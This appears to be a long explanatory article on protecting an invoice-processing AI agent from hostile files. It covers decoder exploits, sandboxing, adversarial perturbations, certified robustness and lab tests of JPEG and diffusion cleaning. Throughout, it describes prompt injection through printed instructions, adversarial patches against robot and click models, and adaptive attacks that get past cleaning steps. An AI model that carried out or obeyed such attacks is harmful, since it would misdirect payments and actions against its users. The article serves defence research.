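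A year later, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered an iMessage attack that it named FORCEDENTRY and attributed to the spyware company NSO Group. The hostile file had a name ending in ".gif" but was a PDF, and it exploited a flaw in a decoder for JBIG2, an old format for scanned pages. BlastDoor did not stop the attack because iMessage handled apparent GIFs in another process first. In response, Apple limited the formats that this process could decode and moved GIF decoding into BlastDoor.

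A sandbox protects only against files that go through it, and more programs may open an attachment than its owner realizes. On the Pixel 9, Project Zero found a second process that decoded incoming audio, apparently to make messages searchable. The operator of the accounts agent would have to look for similar cases, such as a mail program that makes thumbnails of attachments before the cleaner has processed them.

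In September 2023, Apple and Citizen Lab reported a flaw in libwebp, Google's decoder for WebP images, that attackers were already exploiting. Chrome, Firefox and many other programs contained copies of libwebp, and each needed an update. One of these programs was Pillow, on which Koch and colleagues built ImSan. An image cleaner like ImSan would therefore also have needed the update if its policy accepted WebP.

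### Safer languages and fewer formats

Chromium's rule is that code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. Most common decoders are written in C or C++, which count as unsafe because they don't prevent memory errors. An agent that processes invoices from strangers can't avoid untrustworthy input, but its designers can use a decoder written in a memory-safe language, take away the decoder's privileges, or do both.

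WhatsApp has rewritten some of its media code in Rust, a memory-safe language. InfoQ's *WhatsApp Deploys Rust-Based Media Parser to Block Malware on 3 Billion Devices* (2026) traces the effort to Stagefright and reports that 90,000 lines of Rust replaced 160,000 lines of C++. Meta's *Rust at Scale* (2026) presents the rollout of this "media consistency library" to billions of devices as proof that Rust is ready for production on a global scale. The rollout is good evidence that the change is practical, but it doesn't show how many attacks the new code prevents.

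The decoder itself has to be written in a safe language, not just the code that calls it. Chromium warns that many Android functions look like Java, a safe language, but pass the file to C++ code, so it does not count them as safe. Similarly, vLLM is a Python package, and Chromium lists Python as a safe language, but the faulty JPEG 2000 decoder was written in C. A cleaner written in Python using Pillow also depends on C libraries for most of its decoding.

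Rust also has an "unsafe" mode that lets programmers turn off some of the protections. Chromium accepts code that uses it only if the unsafe parts are small, documented, and closed off behind a safe interface. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. A Rust decoder might still misidentify a polyglot or use up the server's memory on a file that expands enormously.

Accepting fewer formats is often simpler than rewriting decoders. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes a server, built around vLLM, that refuses all media unless the operator enables them. It accepts only H.264 and H.265 video and includes no software video decoder, so it cannot open other video formats. NVIDIA gives no security reason for limiting formats, but the limit does what Project Zero recommends. Decoding on the graphics processor avoids the risky code in software decoders but relies on other code that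 is also risky. On the Pixel 10, for example, the way out of the media process was a driver for video-decoding hardware.

Unstructured's *feat*, a code change in a project that prepares documents for language models, replaced the usual OpenCV package with one built without FFmpeg, a video library that a tool reading only scanned pages does not need. This eliminated 14 known flaws, and the developers confirmed that text recognition still worked on a real document image.

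Size limits help against small compressed files that expand to gigabytes when decoded. vLLM's *Security* lists default limits of about 179 million pixels for an image, and 25 megabytes and ten minutes for a recording. The scanned invoice has 1.6 million pixels and the voice message lasts thirty seconds, so the small firm could set much lower limits without rejecting ordinary mail. *Security* also recommends listing the websites from which the server may fetch media. Neither measure would contain an attacker who had exploited a decoder flaw with a small file from a permitted site.

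### What a sandbox contains and what it lets through

Suppose the cleaner decodes each invoice in a sandbox that can read only that file, has no network connection, and can send back only an image of fixed dimensions. If the file exploits the decoder, the attacker's code runs, but the sandbox limits what it can do next. The Chromium project designs its browser on the assumption that an attacker may be able to run any code inside the sandbox of a process that displays web pages.

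| What a hostile invoice might do | Decoder has the agent's access | Decoder is in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attacker's code | Yes | Yes, inside the sandbox |
| Read other emails or stored passwords | Yes | No |
| Send data over the network | Yes | No |
| Return a false picture | Yes | Yes |
| Deliver an adversarial perturbation | Yes | Yes |
| Deliver a planted instruction | Yes | Yes |

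Both "No" entries depend on details that are easy to get wrong. If one sandbox handles the whole day's mail, code from the first hostile invoice can read or alter every invoice after it, so the cleaner should start a fresh sandbox for each file. The sandbox should also be unable to reach hardware drivers it doesn't need, since the exploits on both Pixel phones escaped through a driver.

Chromium recommends letting only a bare grid of pixels leave the sandboxed, low-privilege process that decodes a picture, as Dangerzone does for documents. The code that passes the grid to the more privileged program still carries some risk, but Chromium accepts it because that code is much smaller and easier to test than a PNG decoder.

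Isolation also takes time and memory. The Chromium project reports that starting a new process for untrustworthy data sometimes uses too many resources, and that its own rule for handling such data has kept developers from releasing features. But when researchers sandboxed image, video and audio decoders in Firefox, they measured only a minor effect on how fast pages loaded. A browser may decode dozens of pictures for one page, whereas an agent that handles a few hundred invoices a day has time to start a new sandbox for each.

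None of this changes what a correctly working decoder outputs. If the invoice is a valid JPEG, the sandbox has nothing to block, and the line planted among the payment terms is just as legible after decoding. Adversarial perturbations in the image's pixels or the voice message's samples also survive decoding. Under Chromium's policy, even input simple enough to parse safely remains untrustworthy afterwards.

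The decoder's sandbox does not limit the privileges of the agent that receives the picture. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, likens Chromium's rule to his "lethal trifecta" for agents, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The accounts agent has all three if it can read the mailbox, open a stranger's invoice and send a reply.

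## What theory says a cleaning step can guarantee

ImSan, the tool that rebuilds image files, disarmed all 392 polyglots in its test, but a test can't rule out failure on other files. Proofs that cover every possible file are practical for simple file formats. The available proofs about how a trained model interprets a picture cover much less.

### Formats with a simple grammar

In computer science, a language is any set of allowed strings, and a grammar is a set of rules that defines it. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applies these ideas to the data that programs receive, an approach known as language-theoretic security. Designers define exactly which inputs are valid, and a recognizer accepts only those before the rest of the program processes any input. A sound recognizer accepts nothing outside the language, and a terminating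 one always reaches an answer.

The language determines how powerful the recognizer must be. The simplest languages need only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. If one value determines the structure of another part of the file, as a length field does in a JPEG, the grammar is at least context-sensitive and generally needs a more powerful recognizer. For some languages, no program can decide in every case whether an input is valid. Sassaman and colleagues put PDF in this group, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript. They recommend designing formats that need the least powerful recognizer possible.

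Dangerzone's sandbox outputs a grid of pixels, which is about as simple as a format can be because every byte string of one fixed length is valid. If the code that counts the bytes is correct, no attacker can get anything but a string of that length past it.

Simple formats also prevent programs from disagreeing about a file, as they did about the amount in the bank transfer that opened as either a PDF or a TIFF. Even within one format, no general method can prove that two recognizers accept the same inputs if the grammar is complicated enough. Sassaman and colleagues use this to explain why intrusion detection systems miss attacks. Such a system watches the data going into another program, and it has to process that data exactly as the program would. Normalization works better because it removes the ambiguous and complicated parts before the program receives the data.

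The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so an attacker who takes over the decoder can still return a false picture.

### Pixels without a grammar

Counting bytes cannot distinguish a harmless invoice from one with an adversarial perturbation, because both are valid pixel grids of the same size. If a defender instead defined harmless pictures as those the model reads correctly, the recognizer would have to reproduce the model's behavior and also determine the correct reading, which is an even harder version of the monitor's problem.

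Another idea is to filter out every pattern that the model uses but people cannot see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a reason to expect that this would reduce accuracy. For a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature f as a number computed from the picture x. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the expected value of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this is still true after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not after such an attack. Ordinary training rewards a model for using either kind.

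To test whether such features exist, the researchers slightly altered the pictures in a training set so that a standard classifier assigned them to different classes, then relabeled each picture with its new class. To a person, the pictures would look mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "cat". A new model trained only on this set still classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. Since the visible content did not match the labels, the model must have learned from patterns in the alterations that also occur in real pictures of each class.

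A filter that removed all these faint patterns would discard information the model uses on unaltered pictures. Safe cleaning may still be possible, since people recognize dogs without these patterns. The models in the experiments classified photographs, and a model reading printed digits may depend less on faint patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial perturbations can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of model weights that do not rely on patterns in the data. The difference could matter to a defender because retraining might remove such a bug, whereas independently trained models tend to learn similar non-robust features. That similarity would explain why a perturbation computed on one model sometimes works on another.

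### What rounding removes

Re-encoding a picture as a JPEG discards some faint patterns, and simple arithmetic shows which ones. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat to finely checkered. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern. The encoder divides the coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies it back. With a step of 16, this happens:

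| Coefficient before encoding | Divided by 16 | Rounded | Coefficient after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.19 | 2 | 32 |
| 38 | 2.38 | 2 | 32 |
| 45 | 2.81 | 3 | 48 |
| 39 | 2.44 | 2 | 32 |
| 41 | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

If the original coefficient is 35, adding 3 doesn't change the result, but adding 10 does. Lossy coding thus tends to remove small changes and keep large ones. The last two rows show an exception. Going from 39 to 41 crosses a rounding boundary at 40, so a change of 2 grows to 16. Any rounding scheme that can produce more than one result has such boundaries, so rounding alone can't guarantee that every change below a certain size disappears.

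A change that survives rounding may still be hard to see. Changing one brightness coefficient by 16 alters the 64 pixels of its block by about 2 grey levels each (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 255, while black print may differ from white paper by 200 levels. A larger rounding step would remove more of the perturbation but eventually damage the small print too. Encoding the picture again with the same steps removes little more, because the coefficients are already close to multiples of those steps.

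Laboratory tests are needed to measure how much JPEG compression reduces the attack success rate. Tests on audio have found that some codecs preserve perturbations.

### Why altered pictures are hard to detect

A cleaner that cannot remove every perturbation could instead try to detect altered pictures and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detection methods and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The methods relied on properties that altered pictures do not necessarily have.

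Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector labels a clean picture correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within a distance ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with this detector could build a classifier that labels every version within ε/2 correctly, without rejecting any:

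1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of it for a picture that the detector accepts, and use that picture's label.

The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

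The search would be far too slow to use, but the theorem can be used to check published claims. The results claimed for one detector of attacks on small photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier achieved 30% at the same attack distance. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best of the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke several.

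A detector might still succeed despite this proof if unlimited searching made robust classification much easier, though Tramèr cites evidence that the main limit is training data, not computing time. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, which can change a small area by any amount, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a true distance.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) applies a cryptographic tool, the time-lock puzzle, to filtering. Such a puzzle cannot be solved in less than a preset amount of time. If a filter has to be much faster than the model behind it, an attacker could hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so the filter could not inspect the request. Like most results in cryptography, this one depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. It also describes what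 an attacker could do in principle, and an ordinary fraudulent invoice is unlikely to contain such a puzzle.

### A guarantee from random noise

One method, randomized smoothing, gives a guarantee for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add different random noise to many copies of a picture and have a classifier label each one. The most common label becomes the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

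Let p be the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. In the two-class bound, no change to the picture smaller than the radius R can alter the answer, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of a change to the picture here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in it.

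The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p, which separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance d toward the boundary, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The answer stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which is true when d is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. A change of size 0.5 would leave the winning label with at least 63% of the vote, but a change of 0.6 could reduce it to 47%.

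A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over all of them is about 0.38 grey levels per value. Since image files normally store whole grey levels, an attacker could use the same total change to alter about 22,000 values by one level each. Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius.

The guarantee has drawbacks. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each value by about 64 grey levels, which could make an invoice's small print unreadable. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label at radius 0.5 for 49% of pictures, and at radius 3 for only 12%. They also had to estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture. With that many copies, the method had at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large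 a radius.

A file cleaner that adds noise once and passes the picture on cannot provide this guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the vote. If the attacker's change was smaller than R, the vote gives the same label as it would for the original picture, but that label may be wrong.

### From a label to a payment

The accounts agent writes sentences and makes tool calls. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, explain why voting on whole answers doesn't work. A vocabulary of T tokens and a maximum answer length of L tokens allow on the order of T^L possible answers, so noisy copies of one invoice might produce hundreds of differently worded summaries, none with a majority, even if they all mean the same thing.

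Their solution is to have a second model sort the answers into a few groups before the vote. The groups can be "harmful" and "harmless", a robot's fixed set of actions, or sets of answers with the same meaning. They tested the harmful/harmless grouping on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with pictures altered to make it comply with harmful requests. They could certify that it would keep refusing some requests, but for others it already gave mostly harmful answers, so there was no refusal to certify. Using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four data-center processors and gave about half the radius obtained with 10,000.

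The proof allows the sorting model to make mistakes, but it assumes the model is as likely to mistake harmful answers for harmless ones as the reverse. If the first kind of mistake were more common, the certified radius could be too large.

A certificate that an answer is "harmless" doesn't protect the account number, because a payment to the wrong account may look like any other payment. A designer could have the vote compare the exact arguments of the tool call, but p would then be the probability that every argument comes out the same. If the model reads each digit correctly in 99% of noisy copies, and its errors are independent, it reads an eight-digit account number correctly in about 92% of them. At σ = 0.25, that reduces the certified radius from 0.58 to 0.36. Including the payee and the total in the vote would reduce it further, and the agent's next step would need a new certificate.

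In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to certify a safety filter against an attacker who changes both the picture and the accompanying text. They prove that separate certificates for picture and text can't simply be combined, because two changes that are each safe alone may flip the filter's decision together. In their main test, the joint certificate covered an average of about three tokens added to the end of the text. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average was 0.33. Certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 data-center processor.

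Delattre and colleagues' average picture radius of 3.76 is not directly comparable with 0.58 because the two filters use different decision rules. Their filter flags an input if the estimated probability of an "unsafe" vote exceeds 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. With σ = 1, an input that gets "unsafe" votes half the time has a certified radius of about 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority rule. The low threshold makes alarms hard to suppress, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

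*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to a model's internal representations, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) applies it to changes in meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey from March 2026, concludes that certificates are best suited to individual perception components, and that it remains difficult to certify how a complete model writes answers and follows instructions.

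### Why a legible instruction gets through

Even a certificate for the whole agent would not protect against the line planted among the invoice's payment terms, because adding a legible sentence changes thousands of pixels by up to 200 grey levels, far outside any of these radii.

Making the cleaner stronger doesn't solve this, because a useful cleaner has to keep any payment terms a supplier might print, and it can't know their wording in advance. If it keeps every legible sentence without judging its meaning, it also keeps legible instructions. It could still remove text too small or pale for a person to read while leaving normal print intact. Another option is a program that passes on only fields with a strict grammar, such as a total or an account number. An instruction can't fit in a field that allows only digits, but an attacker could still put their own account number there.

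SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a form field, and the database executes it. Parameterized queries solve this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025, David C warns against expecting the same solution for language models. A model receives instructions and data as one series of tokens and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the two. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

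*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that markers around untrusted text help but don't create a cryptographic separation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforcing a separation. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in other kinds of model, or controls outside the model that block a payment regardless of what the model has read. It also doesn't estimate how often an injection would succeed.

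### Raising the attacker's cost

A cleaning step may be worth running even if it only makes attacks harder, since few security measures prevent them completely. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder, such as marking which content is data, but warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

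How much this helps depends on how easily an attacker can try again. If a cleaner reduces the success rate from 60% to 2%, an attacker who can send only one invoice will probably fail. With 100 invoices, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes. An invoice that works once may also work against every other firm that uses the same cleaner and model.

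Cleaning can make adversarial perturbations harder to use, since the attacker may have to find out which cleaner the firm uses or make a change large enough for the bookkeeper to notice. An attacker who uses a printed instruction has to do neither, because the cleaner is designed to keep print legible. If the cleaner also converts the page to text, it may help the attacker, since there is evidence that models follow instructions more readily in typed text than in a picture.

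## Laboratory tests of cleaning images

JPEG rounding removes some faint changes and enlarges others, so only measurements can show how much a cleaning step lowers the attack success rate. Researchers have published such measurements since at least 2016. Many early results looked excellent because the attackers did not account for the cleaning.

### From the 2018 retests to purification

In early 2018, input transformations seemed among the most promising defenses for image classifiers. One research group used compression, cropping and bit-depth reduction, which reduces the number of possible color values. Another resized each picture by a random amount and added a blank border of random width. Both groups reported that classifiers kept much of their accuracy under attack.

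Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested these two defenses and seven others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Most attacks rely on the model's gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Rounding and random choices disrupt the gradient, so the standard attacks had failed to find harmful changes that still existed. After the researchers adapted their attacks, six of the nine defenses failed completely and a seventh failed in part. Accuracy under attack fell to zero with either of the two input-transformation defenses. Lin, Guo and colleagues recount in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) that adaptive attacks later got past such transformations on MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model.

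DiffPure (2022) cleans images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming picture, enough to mask a faint perturbation, then has the diffusion model remove the noise. Because the model learned from ordinary pictures, it tends to fill in ordinary detail rather than the attacker's pattern.

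*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as the canonical diffusion-based defense for images and reports that adaptive attacks have broken such defenses by taking the whole denoising process into account. Some of the defenses' apparent strength may have come from randomness, as with the 2018 defenses. Lin and colleagues cite one re-evaluation that attributes a purifier's robustness mainly to randomness, and another that judges purifiers by a majority vote over several purified copies. According to the survey, nobody has yet published an adaptive attack that breaks CoDefend, a purifier for models that combine images and text. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence of robustness, given that adaptive attacks broke DiffPure.

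### What each step does to a picture

Bit-depth reduction is the simplest of these steps. With three bits, each color value has eight levels, about 36 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. As with JPEG rounding, most small changes disappear, but a change that crosses a rounding boundary grows to about 36. Black print on white paper stays clearly legible after either step, while pale print may merge with the background.

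Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. If an attacker has made one pixel slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, the two changes largely cancel. The averaging also fades the thin strokes of small letters. Shrinking a picture averages neighboring pixels too, and permanently discards some detail.

Random padding moves the picture but leaves most color values unchanged. An experiment in *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) helps to explain why this works. The main test model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, divides a picture into patches 14 pixels wide. The researchers shifted a picture with an adversarial perturbation sideways, wrapping the pixels that fell off one edge around to the other. A shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 did not. The longer shift kept the same pixels together in each patch, one patch further along.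 On two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, most shifts also weakened the attack substantially, except those of one or two whole patches.

A perturbation's effect depends partly on where its pixels fall within the model's patches. Padding, resizing and rotation disturb that alignment. Shifting clean pictures had little effect on accuracy, because moving a word three pixels to the right does not change the word.

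Chen and colleagues built a defense on this finding that smooths the picture lightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. They tested it with LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about text in photographs. The model answered 48.6% correctly on clean pictures, but only 14.9% after an attack that changed no color value by more than two levels. Quantization, which rounds values much as bit-depth reduction does, raised accuracy under attack to 25.5% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 0.6 percentage points. The new defense raised accuracy under attack to 43.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. F3, a more elaborate purifier based on noise, reached only 23.7% under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

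Those figures come from a fixed attack computed on the undefended model. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense and report that it still did better than no defense.

### Fixed attacks on models that click and answer

Agents that operate a computer often use a model that receives a screenshot and returns the coordinates of the next click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, on desktop, web and mobile screens. They had full access to both models and changed each color value in the screenshots by at most 16 levels. The untargeted attack succeeded if the model made any wrong click, while the targeted attack succeeded only if the model clicked on an element the attacker had chosen, such as a checkout button.

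The researchers then cleaned the altered screenshots with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur. They had not accounted for either step when they prepared the attack.

| Model and cleaning step | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Any wrong click | Attacker's chosen click |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
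| UGround, none | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| UGround, blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

Both steps reduced the targeted rate to below 5%. The untargeted rate stayed higher, partly because cleaning causes some wrong clicks by itself. JPEG compression lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots by five percentage points, so at least 6% of the tasks it had completed before compression failed without any attack. Ran and Zhao state that their results don't establish robustness against an attacker who prepares for the cleaning.

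In May 2026, Yang, Yang and colleagues tested a different kind of attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*. They used faint changes to a picture to make a model carry out a task other than the one the user had typed. In one test, the user asked whether the picture showed any cutlery, and the attacker wanted the model to answer as if the question had been about an animal. The researchers computed the changes on MiniGPT4-llama2, then tried the pictures on that model and four other open models of the same older generation.

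The table gives the average success rate over five models and three collections of pictures, with the lowest and highest of the 15 results.

| Defense | Average success | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 51.8% to 100% |
| Cropped copies used to correct the answer | 31.2% | 0% to 71.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 24.0% | 4.9% to 38.8% |
| Random rotation | 23.7% | 9.8% to 35.0% |
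| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 15.1% | 5.9% to 24.5% |
| Vote over five partly masked copies | 2.9% | 0% to 9.8% |

All three transformations reduced the attack's success rate in every case but never stopped the attack completely. JPEG compression worked best, though the comparison is not quite fair because the attackers had accounted for resizing, rotation and blur when preparing the images, but not for JPEG compression.

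The vote did much better. It resembles the vote behind randomized smoothing, but it has no certificate and requires five runs of the model for each picture. Yang and colleagues report no accuracy on clean pictures for these defenses, so their results can't show whether the vote's protection justifies the extra computation and any loss of accuracy. A mask that blacks out a fifth of the pixels at random could easily make an account number harder to read.

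### Attackers who expect compression

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) tested one compression setting against a fixed and an adaptive attack. Their main target was π0, a model that controls a robot arm using camera pictures and a written task. The attack was a sticker on the robot's gripper that covered about 2% of the wrist camera's picture. Without a defense, the sticker made π0 fail an average of 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, across four groups of simulated tasks.

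Mild compression did little to stop the sticker, which still broke 75% to 100% of tasks in two of the groups at JPEG quality 75 and above. At about quality 50 and below, the failure rate dropped to between 0% and 12% in three groups. In the fourth, which contains longer tasks, it never fell below 16%, even at quality 10. This may be because a long task gives the robot more chances to make a mistake.

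The researchers then designed a sticker to work despite the compression. At quality 50, this adaptive attack succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 2% for the fixed attack. (The 2% figure probably leaves out the group of longer tasks, which would have raised it.) Testing with the fixed attack therefore understated the risk by a factor of 14, but compression still prevented most of the failures the undefended robot would have had. Without the sticker, the robot completed 71% to 100% of its tasks across the compression settings, compared with 87% to 98% without compression, so some settings may have noticeably reduced its performance.

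PRAC, an earlier attack on a shopping agent, follows the same pattern at higher success rates. Lin and colleagues report that on Qwen3-VL, a recent open model, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and an adaptive attack raised it to 53.3%.

An attacker can benefit from preparing for compression without knowing the exact setting. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG at quality 20 on photographs containing text, which the attacks altered by at most eight levels. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.6% of the questions correctly when the attacks were prepared only for milder compression. The figure fell to 58.5% when the researchers added an attack prepared for a wider range that included quality 20. Keeping the setting secret is therefore useful only if attackers can't guess the likely range.

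The same study tested how much of JPEG's protection comes from rounding. The researchers predicted what share of the rounded coefficients would return to their clean values, then compared this with how often the model withstood the attack. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.19 for the text photographs and 0.26 for shopping pages, so rounding accounts for only part of the effect.

### Purification at full size

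Lin and colleagues mainly studied diffusion purification, which earlier tests on agents had left out. In their main test, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B looks at a shop page with five products and has to pick the one the user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64 levels per color value, to make the agent choose it. The change is visible, but people could still recognize the products.

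The attackers prepared these photos to keep working after ordinary web processing. Without any processing, the photos misled the agent on 37 of 60 pages. They still misled the agent on 31 pages after the researchers halved each photo's dimensions, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again.

Purification worked much better. With a fast version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, the agent chose correctly on 85% of the 60 attacked pages. The best ordinary transformation that did no more damage to clean pages than the purifier reached 40%. JPEG compression at quality 10 reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points, while the purifier lowered it by 3. These figures are rough because the test used only 60 pages, but the gap between 85% and 40% is far too large to be chance, and it also appeared on a second set of pages and a second model.

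These attackers knew which model the agent used but did not know about the purifier. Adaptive attacks broke earlier purifiers, so the 85% does not measure how well this one would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

The accuracy lost to purification and the time it takes depend heavily on how the software handles large pictures. Diffusion models usually work at a small fixed size, so many purifiers first shrink the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, which would leave the scanned invoice with only 4% of its pixels. The alternative is to purify the picture at full size in overlapping tiles. The table shows how many percentage points each purifier took off accuracy on clean pictures, and how long it took to make one purified copy of a shop page.

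| Purifier | Cost on photographs with text | Cost on shop pages | Seconds per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, fast version, shrunken picture | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, original 200 steps, full size | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, fast version, full size | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| SSNI, full size | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, full size | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

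The small gain for DiffCAP on text is within the margin of error. The fast version's 4-point loss depends on a vote over 20 purified copies of each picture, because different copies sometimes led to different answers. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds for these photographs, so 20 take 28 seconds. When the researchers averaged the scores of four copies instead, the loss rose to 10.8 points.

An accounts department could wait half a minute for an invoice, but the kind of error a purifier might introduce is a more serious problem. A smudged 3 is still smudged after blurring, so a careful reader would question it, whereas a generative model could redraw it as a clear 8. Accuracy tests count both as wrong answers, but a bookkeeper who sees only the purified page would be much less likely to notice the mistaken 8.

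Some purifiers try to estimate an attack's location or strength and adjust the noise to match. On the shop pages, this was no more robust than using a fixed amount of noise. Defenders can therefore omit the estimator, a complicated component that an attacker might try to mislead.

### A picture that compression left almost unharmed

The attack that best withstood cleaning was also the least restricted. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) placed a patch in view of a robot's camera, as Tae and Lee had done. Their patch, called DURA, looks like an ordinary object or picture. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, but the patch must stay within a small area.

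The researchers tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and added noise on two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. At JPEG quality 10, the strongest compression in the test, OpenVLA failed 90% of its tasks and π0-FAST failed all of them. Under the other two defenses, the failure rate stayed between 98% and 100%.

These percentages include tasks that the robots would have failed anyway. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed about 23% of its tasks and π0-FAST about 14%. An ordinary picture in the same place raised the rates to 39.5% and 20.8%. Severe compression may also have caused some failures by itself. But these effects don't explain the result, because the researchers also measured how often the robots performed the particular action the attacker wanted, such as standing still, and most of the defenses changed that rate little. It dropped most at JPEG quality 10 and at three bits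 per color value, mainly for OpenVLA.

Han and colleagues also printed the patch and put it in front of a real robot arm, which stopped while the patch was in view and resumed when they took it away. Printing and photographing a picture changes its colors, sharpness and position, so a patch that works on a real robot has already survived a rough kind of cleaning.

### Why the results differ so much

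JPEG compression left fixed attacks with a success rate of about 2% in one robot test and 90% or more in another. The most obvious reason is that attacks alter images in different ways. Compression mainly removes fine detail. The perturbations in MissClick and the May 2026 injection study were small changes to individual pixels. The DURA patch is smoother than the noise-like patches of earlier attacks and contains recognizable shapes. A cleaner that destroyed shapes of that size would also prevent the robot from making out the objects it has to pick up.

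Size matters too, but it doesn't explain all the results. The DRIFT sticker was small and conspicuous, and its pixels could take any value. Strong compression still stopped it most of the time, presumably because the sticker relied on fine patterns. The two robot studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

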